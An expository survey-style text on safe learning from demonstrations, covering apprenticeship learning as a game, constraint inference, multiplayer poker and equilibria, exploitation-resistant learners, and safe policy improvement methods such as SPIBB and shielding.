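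Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), treat learning as a zero-sum game. The learner chooses a policy ψ, and an imaginary opponent chooses the weights w on the features to make the learner look as bad as possible compared with the demonstrator:

v\* = max_ψ min_w [w · μ(ψ) − w · μ_E]

Here μ(ψ) and μ_E are the average feature totals of the learner and the demonstrator. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The opponent's best move is to put all the weight on the feature where the learner improves least on the demonstrator, so the learner maximises its smallest improvement. The value v\* is never below zero, because the learner can always match the demonstrator.

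In a simulated three-lane highway, one demonstrator drove at top speed and had 1.1 collisions per second. The learner drove just as fast but had 0.5. The theorem doesn't guarantee this improvement, because v\* is zero when no one can drive faster than the demonstrator. Another demonstrator drove slowly, hit cars on purpose and left the road. The learner drove at medium speed and avoided both, as it also did with no demonstrator. The fast demonstrator therefore made the learner less safe than it would have been alone, because slowing down would have counted as doing worse than the demonstrator.

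The second method is designed for demonstrations of mixed quality. Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization*, aim to beat every demonstration on every cost. Let f_k(ξ) be the learner's cost on feature k and f_k(ξ̃) a demonstrator's. The subdominance measures how far the learner falls short of winning by a chosen margin:

Σ_k max(0, α_k · [f_k(ξ) − f_k(ξ̃)] + β_k)

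The constants α_k and β_k set the margin. With both set to 1, a learner that takes 4 seconds when the demonstrator took 6 adds nothing to the sum. A path 0.2 units less smooth than the demonstrator's adds 1.2. Bad demonstrations are easy to beat by the full margin, so they have little influence on what the learner does.

A learner that does at least as well as the demonstrators on every feature also does at least as well under any non-negative weighting of the features, even if each demonstrator weighs them differently. Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on 20 people moving a computer cursor to a target, using position, speed and acceleration along two axes as features. The learner matched or beat 78% of unseen human movements on all six features. A standard method that infers a reward did so for 50%, or 72% after the researchers removed slow demonstrations from its training data. Shah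 and colleagues' moon-landing learner used a later version of Ziebart's method.

### Dangers missing from the list

Both methods protect only what is on their list of features. Suppose the features for the cliff path are time and effort. A learner that walks along the edge beats every demonstrator on both, so it is 100% superhuman by Ziebart and colleagues' measure, even though it has a 10% chance of falling on each walk.

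In Syed and Schapire's theorem, the guarantee weakens by 2ε_R/(1 − γ) if the features represent the true reward only to within ε_R. This is the same multiple of the error as in the condition for D-REX. If the features omit a catastrophe, ε_R is very large and the guarantee is too weak to be useful. Shah and colleagues' proof that their learner behaves acceptably likewise covers only costs built from the listed features.

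CoCoRL has the same weakness. Suppose one driver passes a tree on the left and another passes it on the right, and the only feature is the car's sideways position. Driving straight into the tree has the same average position as an equal mixture of the two drivers, so the learner would classify it as safe. In Bayesian REX, a network learns the features, but if none of the 64 features reflects a danger, none of the 200,000 rewards can account for it.

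Adding falls to the list of harms for the cliff path helps only if the learner can estimate how often it would fall, and a short trial is unlikely to reveal that. A quantilizer needs neither the list nor the estimate, but it allows harms to become more frequent. A method designed to account for a known danger can rule out any such increase.

### Caution, habit or incompetence?

Constraint inference usually starts from rewards that demonstrators passed up. If the learner knows what the demonstrators wanted, and they didn't take an easy way to get more of it, something may have forbidden it. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, turn this into a method that needs only safe demonstrations:

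1. Learn from the demonstrations how actions change the situation.
2. Take a short stretch of a demonstration, alter the actions slightly at random, and predict what would have happened.
3. If the altered version would have earned more than the original, including its effect on later rewards, treat it as probably forbidden.
4. Train a neural network to mark such situations as unsafe and the demonstrated ones as safe.

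In five simulated robot tasks, this reduced the average number of unsafe steps by 35% to 97% compared with an earlier method that also learned from possibly unsafe behaviour. On one four-legged robot, unsafe steps fell from 82 to 15 per 1,000, and the return rose slightly.

The third step relies on a proof that if the demonstrator's behaviour is the best allowed, anything that would earn more must break a constraint. But if the demonstrator isn't optimal, the better alternative may be something they didn't think of. In American football, a learner using this reasoning would take the coaches' kicks from the two-yard line as evidence of a rule against going for it. Zhang and colleagues don't expect perfect demonstrators in practice, and use the test only as an approximate guide.

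A learner that infers constraints from demonstrations can mistake the demonstrators' incompetence for caution, which usually makes it too timid. If a learner doesn't know about a danger, it takes their caution for incompetence and can remove a safety margin as a result. The first mistake is better for a learner that must not lose its demonstrators' protection, but it prevents the learner from outperforming them.

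More of the same data cannot settle the matter either. People who walk 3 metres from a cliff may fear falling, follow a habit, or misjudge the distance. Ziebart and colleagues cite Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) for the general result that no method can automatically choose the right model of human error without strong assumptions.

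Changing the situation can rule out some explanations. If someone puts up a fence, cautious walkers should move closer to the edge, but habitual ones should not. The same is true if keeping away from the edge takes more time. For walkers who count a fall as 5,000 minutes, the best distance drops from 3 metres to 2 when each metre of distance from the edge adds ten minutes instead of one. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) describes how to collect more informative data by choosing start and goal points close to the suspected danger, so that a demonstrator looking for the shortest safe route has to pass right beside it. Researchers can also ask people which behaviour they prefer. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) uses these preferences to infer both the penalty for each action and how much total penalty is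 acceptable.

Some of a demonstrator's caution may also reflect their own limitations. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that constraint inference recovers every situation from which the demonstrator could no longer avoid failing, rather than the failure itself, such as hitting a tree. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can slow by 5 metres per second each second needs 40 metres to stop. If there is no room to swerve, safe drivers of this car never get within 40 metres of a tree straight ahead at that speed, so their driving looks the same whether the rule is "don't hit the tree" or "don't get within 40 metres at this speed". A learner with brakes twice as good would inherit the 40-metre limit, even though it needs only 20 metres to stop.

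Qadri and colleagues confirmed the effect with a simulated car steering around an obstacle. The learner marked a larger region as unsafe when the car was less agile. They suggest learning a constraint from each of several demonstrators with different abilities and forbidding only what every constraint forbids. A learner could then safely give up the part of the margin that compensated for slow reactions or weak brakes.

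Even good experiments of this kind reveal only what people believe, which may be wrong. Walkers move closer to a cliff when someone puts up a fence, whether they judged the danger correctly or greatly overestimated it. To find out whether their fear is justified, the learner needs to know what happens to people who go near the edge anyway. Romer had such data for football, where failed attempts are common and can lose a team no more than a game, but there may be almost none for rare disasters.

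A habit can also protect people who don't know what it is for. A cook who prepares cassava the traditional way, without knowing that it removes cyanide, might treat a harmless root just as thoroughly. A learner that identified caution by checking whether people adjust their behavior to the danger would dismiss the whole process as mere habit.

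## What changes with more players, shared interests or an uncertain environment?

A guarantee from game theory can protect a learner even if nobody knows what risks the demonstrators were guarding against. But the strongest guarantees cover only two players with exactly opposed interests. Many real situations involve more players, some shared interests, or an environment that isn't an opponent.

### Three players and no floor

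Suppose three people each show heads or tails at the same time. Anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them a point. If all three match, nobody pays. Everyone showing heads is an equilibrium, because anyone who switched alone would lose two points. Everyone showing tails is also an equilibrium, and so is everyone tossing a fair coin. Each player averages zero points in all three equilibria.

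If one player follows the heads equilibrium while the other two follow the tails equilibrium, the first player loses two points every game, even though all three are using equilibrium strategies. Tossing a coin is safer, but it still loses an average of one point per game if the other two always match. No strategy guarantees a better average, so a player's floor is −1, even though players score zero in these equilibria. The other two players can cause the same loss without conspiring if they share a habit of showing heads.

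In a two-player zero-sum game, players who pick different equilibria still end up in an equilibrium together. With more players, they may not, and equilibria are also much harder to compute.

Pluribus, a program for six-player no-limit hold'em, therefore has no guaranteed floor on its results. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm (2019) judged it by whether it consistently beat people. Pluribus learned by playing against copies of itself, without human data. During a hand, it searches ahead while allowing each player four ways to play the rest of the hand: its original strategy and versions that lean towards folding, calling or raising. This discourages lopsided play that an opponent could punish by changing style. Pluribus doesn't adapt to its opponents' habits.

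In the main match, one copy of Pluribus played against five professionals at a time, drawn from a pool of 13. They played 10,000 hands over 12 days, and the professionals shared $50,000 according to their results. Each player kept the same alias throughout, so the professionals could study the program's habits. Pluribus won 48 mb/h, with a standard error of 25, after an adjustment that removes much of the luck. For comparison, a player who folded every hand at a six-player table would lose 250 mb/h. In a second match, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, which won 32 mb/h with a standard error of 15.

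Of the two players, Chris Ferguson lost 25 mb/h and Darren Elias lost 40. Brown and Sandholm suggest that Ferguson may have lost less because he tended to fold in difficult, unfamiliar situations. If so, his caution helped, but the difference is well within the range of luck.

Brown and Sandholm take Pluribus's steady winnings as a sign that the professionals found no weakness to exploit. The winnings are reasonable evidence of what experts can discover in 12 days, but nobody trained an opponent to beat Pluribus. The players also didn't know who else was taking part, so the match didn't test Pluribus against opponents who coordinate. Brown and Sandholm note that in the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft 2, people learned to beat programs that had earlier beaten top players.

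### Checking a change that affects several opponents

Two-player programs can improve part of a strategy during play without becoming more exploitable. Li and Huang (2026), in *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games*, prove a conditional version of this for three or more players. They measure a set of strategies by its gap, the most any single player could gain by changing strategy alone. When one player adopts a new strategy inside a subgame,

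increase in gap ≤ A + ε + ΣM + Θ

- A is the most that player could gain in the subgame if the others kept their strategies.
- ε is the part of that gain the new strategy fails to collect.
- ΣM adds up how much more each opponent could win in the subgame than under the old strategies.
- Θ limits how much the players' total winnings can change. It is zero in poker unless the house takes a fee.

To see why the bound includes every opponent, suppose player 1's new strategy takes a point from player 2 and gives it to player 3. Player 1 is no better off, and player 2 can't win more than before. But player 2 could now avoid the loss by changing strategy, so the gap has risen from 0 to 1. Checking player 2 alone would miss this increase, which shows up only in player 3's gain.

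Li and Huang use the bound to check each new strategy. Their program computes a version of the bound and keeps the old strategy if the result is above a tolerance, here 0.02 antes. They tested this check on three-player versions of Kuhn poker and Leduc hold'em. Without it, a standard method from two-player poker raised the gap by more than the tolerance in 29% of updates in Kuhn poker and 2% in Leduc. The check rejected all of these and accepted 41% of all updates in Kuhn poker and 86% in Leduc. In six-player Kuhn poker, the check took about 27 seconds, while computing the update took 170 minutes.

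Li and Huang suggest attaching the check to programs like Pluribus, but their theorem covers only subgames solved to the end of the hand, and Pluribus often stops searching earlier. A small gap also protects a player less than a floor does. When everyone shows heads in the coin game, the gap is zero, yet a player loses two points if the other two switch together.

### When the worst case isn't what the other player wants

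In a two-player zero-sum game, an opponent who plays to win also does the player as much harm as possible. If the players' interests partly coincide, an opponent pursuing its own interests is no longer the most harmful one, and preparing for the most harmful one can mean giving up cooperation.

*Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games* (Damer and Gini, 2017) uses the Traveller's Dilemma as one of its tests. Two players each name a number from 1 to 10, and both receive the lower number. If the numbers differ, the player who named the lower one gets an extra point and the other loses a point. Naming 1 guarantees a payoff of 1, and no other choice guarantees as much. But if one player is known to name 10, the other does best by naming 9 or 10, and the first player then gets at least 8. Against someone who names 1 out of spite, the first player gets 0. So the choice with the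 highest guaranteed payoff earns one point more against a hostile player but at least seven points fewer with a self-interested one.

Damer and Gini's method, restricted Stackelberg response with safety, handles the two opponents separately. (In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a strategy and the other sees it before replying.) Given a prediction τ̂ of the opponent's strategy, the player chooses the strategy σ that maximises

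w · u(σ, τ̂) + (1 − w) · u(σ, the opponent's best reply to σ)

subject to u(σ, b) ≥ V − r for every move b

Here V is the highest payoff the player can guarantee. The weight w is how much the player trusts the prediction rather than expecting a self-interested opponent. The risk factor r limits how far the player's expected payoff can fall below V against any opponent. In the Traveller's Dilemma, the player must name 1 every time if r = 0. With r = 0.5, the player can name 10 half the time and 1 the other half, which earns at least 5 on average against a self-interested opponent.

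Damer and Gini's main example extends rock-paper-scissors to five moves: rock, Spock, paper, lizard and scissors, arranged in a circle in that order. Each move beats two others and loses to two. A win is worth 1 point and a loss −1. Both players also gain half a point if their moves are neighbours and lose half a point if they aren't. The table gives a player's average payoffs when the opponent is predicted to play rock.

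| Player's strategy | Opponent plays rock | Opponent plays their own best reply | Opponent does the most harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five moves equally | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% Spock, 40% scissors | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.6 |
| Always Spock | 1.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

Against a player who always chooses Spock, a self-interested opponent plays paper and earns 1.5. A hostile one plays lizard, which hurts the player more but earns the opponent only 0.5. The mix in the middle row makes rock a best reply for the opponent, so the player profits whether the prediction is right or the opponent is self-interested. Paper is an equally good reply, so in practice the player would choose Spock slightly less often to break the tie. If r is large enough to allow all three strategies, the method picks the mix when w is below 0.6 and pure Spock when it is above.

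In repeated play, Damer and Gini set r with Safe Policy Selection. They set w by comparing how well the prediction and self-interest explain the opponent's past moves. Against self-interested opponents in the Traveller's Dilemma, the method did well, while restricted Nash responses and Safe Policy Selection alone ended up naming the minimum. When an opponent watched for 50 games and then began exploiting it, the method reacted slowly because it had built up a large allowance for risk.

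A worst-case limit can also fail to rule out any strategy. Damer and Gini describe a game in which the opponent has a punishing move that gives the player the same bad outcome whatever the player does. All strategies then have the same worst case, so the limit r permits all of them. Driving is similar in one respect, since a driver determined to cause a crash may succeed however carefully someone else drives. A rule based only on that driver would treat careful and reckless driving the same.

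*Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) mixes the same two kinds of opponent in fixed proportions. In a safe equilibrium, the other player acts in their own interest with probability 1 − ε and does the most harm possible with probability ε. The paper's example is Chicken, in which two drivers head for a one-lane bridge. If one goes straight and the other swerves, the first gains 1 and the second loses 1. If neither swerves, both lose 10. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver swerves 90% of the time. Once ε exceeds 10%, the safe choice is to swerve every time. If the opponent instead follows a model with probability ε, the safe equilibrium becomes a version of the restricted Nash response that also works with shared interests or more players.

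### Refusing to be exploited

Always swerving is safe, but it rewards drivers who never swerve. *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games* (DiGiovanni and Tewari, 2021) studies this problem in a milder version of Chicken, where both players get 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, that player gets 0.25 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 0.5. Taking turns to go straight gives each an average of 0.625. But if one player always learns the best response, an opponent who knows this can go straight every time and get 1 per game, leaving the learner with 0.25.

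The LAFF algorithm works down a list of approaches, starting with those that could earn the most, and drops an approach when its average reward falls below a target. It can learn a best response, press for a deal in its own favour, propose a fair split, or play for the highest reward it can guarantee itself. If its best response earns less than a chosen fairness threshold, LAFF enforces the fair split instead. In Chicken, it does this by playing its own half of the turn-taking, whatever the opponent does. An opponent who always goes straight then averages 0.5, less than the 0.625 available from taking turns.

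LAFF itself averages 0.125 against this opponent, half of what it could guarantee by always swerving. So a player who wants to discourage exploitation may have to accept a result below its guaranteed floor, which is never necessary in a two-player zero-sum game. DiGiovanni and Tewari's theorem guarantees that an opponent with a fixed, exploitative strategy can't average more than its fair share in the long run, but it doesn't guarantee that LAFF will reach its own floor against every opponent.

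In a tournament across 11 games, a bullying program averaged 0.91 against a learner that adapted to it and 0.61 against LAFF. But LAFF also did worse against the bully than the adaptive learner did, averaging 0.49 compared with 0.63. Refusing to give in therefore helps LAFF only if it changes what opponents do, which requires them to know about the refusal or learn from it. In a simulation where successful programs became more common, LAFF took over the population on average. However, a bully paired with a learner that gives in was also an equilibrium of the tournament, so the better outcome isn't assured.

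### Treating nature as an opponent

A learner can choose the policy that does best under the least favourable model consistent with its data, even though the environment has no interests of its own. Researchers call this problem a robust Markov decision process. The allowed models form an uncertainty set, Ξ, which includes a margin of error around each estimate. This margin shrinks as the number of records grows.

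This can be far too cautious. In *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017) tested it on a five-by-five grid, where the learner had to reach the opposite corner and moves sometimes went astray. The robust learner stayed in the middle of the grid, where it had the most data, and ignored the goal. In the worst model in the set, every action with little data goes badly at once, which is very unlikely when no opponent is choosing the outcomes.

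Ignoring the uncertainty is no better. A learner that treated its estimates as accurate improved on the demonstrator on average but fairly often produced a terrible policy. It adopted actions that appeared in the data only once or twice if those attempts happened to go well. Choosing the action with the highest estimated value favours actions whose value the data exaggerate, so some pessimism about rarely tried actions is justified even though the environment isn't adversarial.

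One way to make the criterion less cautious is to compare the learner's average return J with that of its demonstrator π_D in each model M:

max_π min_{M ∈ Ξ} [J(π, M) − J(π_D, M)]

A model in which storms slow every route no longer leads the learner to stay at home, because the storms slow the demonstrator too. Solving this problem exactly is computationally hard, so Laroche and colleagues use a simpler rule.

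### Copying the demonstrator where data are scarce

Their method, safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), counts how often the demonstrator took each action in each situation, N(s, a). If the count is below a threshold N_min, the learner has to keep the demonstrator's probability:

π(a | s) = π_D(a | s) whenever N(s, a) < N_min

SPIBB keeps the demonstrator's probability for any action with too few records, and can move the remaining probability to whichever well-recorded action looks best. Suppose the threshold is 20 records and, in one situation, the demonstrator took action A 60 times, B 30 times and C 10 times. If the demonstrator's probabilities match these counts, the learner keeps C at 10% and gives the other 90% to the better of A and B. In a situation with almost no records, it copies the demonstrator completely. A data biased response also uses counts to set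 how far it trusts the data, but it assumes the worst where data are scarce, while SPIBB assumes that the demonstrator chose well.

Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's average return is no more than ζ below the demonstrator's, where

ζ = [4V/(1 − γ)] · √[(2/N_min) · ln(2|S||A| · 2^|S| / δ)] − estimated improvement

V is the largest possible return, |S| and |A| are the numbers of situations and actions, and γ is the discount factor. In the grid, V is at most 1, γ is 0.95, and there are 25 situations and four actions. With δ = 5%, reducing the first term to 0.1 would take about 33 million records of each action in each situation. The experiments used thresholds such as 20, which are too low for the formula to give any guarantee.

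Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 data sets for each test and averaged the results of the worst 1% of trained policies. SPIBB stayed close to the demonstrator's level or above it, apart from slight failures with very small data sets and low thresholds. On randomly generated tasks with a nearly optimal demonstrator, only the SPIBB methods stayed safe. With a poor demonstrator, they were unnecessarily cautious when data were scarce. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaces the threshold with a limit on how far the policy can change, which is tighter where the data are less certain. This allows more improvement and still has a proof of safety.

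*Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) reduces the data needed by pooling records from situations known to have the same probabilities, such as an equal chance of slipping on every icy square. It also treats nature as a player, first hostile and then helpful, to find the lowest and highest value each situation could have. These limits hold whatever the true probabilities are, so they can rule out some actions without any data. Together, the techniques cut the data requirement by several orders of magnitude.

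### What the count rule leaves out

SPIBB protects average performance, and a count of 20 is weak evidence about rare disasters. Suppose the walkers on the cliff path usually stay 3 metres from the edge but have walked 1 metre from it 20 times. The records would probably contain no fall, so the learner would treat the closer path as well tested and take it every time. The proof covers this danger only if there is far more data. The required threshold grows with the square of V, so a penalty ten times as large needs a hundred times as many records.

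The rule also requires the probability that the demonstrator would take each action, which nobody knows for people. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, estimate these probabilities from the same records and prove a slightly weaker guarantee. In their tests, using the estimate reduced performance only a little. But in situations that never appear in the records, their estimate gives every action equal probability, so a learner that copies it in an unrecorded emergency acts at random, regardless of what a person would have done.

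Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object that SPIBB assumes a safe demonstrator and sets no floor of its own. They add a shield, a filter that removes dangerous actions before the learner starts to improve:

1. Put a range around the probability of each possible outcome, so that all the ranges together very probably contain the true values.
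2. For each action, calculate the chance of reaching the goal without entering an unsafe situation, assuming the least favourable probabilities in those ranges and the safest choices afterwards.
3. Remove actions for which this chance is below a threshold, and run SPIBB on the rest.

The learner therefore uses worst-case estimates for named disasters and ordinary estimates for everything else. In most tests across four benchmark tasks, the shield prevented unsafe policies and improved both average and worst-case performance, especially with little data. This seems better than applying worst-case reasoning to the whole return, which kept the robust learner in the middle of the grid.

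The shield requires someone to list the unsafe situations and to know which outcomes are possible, though not how likely they are. It can also need a lot of data. With the formula Galesloot and colleagues use for the ranges, confirming with 95% confidence that a path has at most a 1% risk of a fall would take about 18,000 walks without a fall. They note that tighter formulas exist, and an exact calculation for this case needs only about 300. The shield also doesn't count risks the learner has already taken, so a long series of permitted actions can add up to more risk than the threshold.
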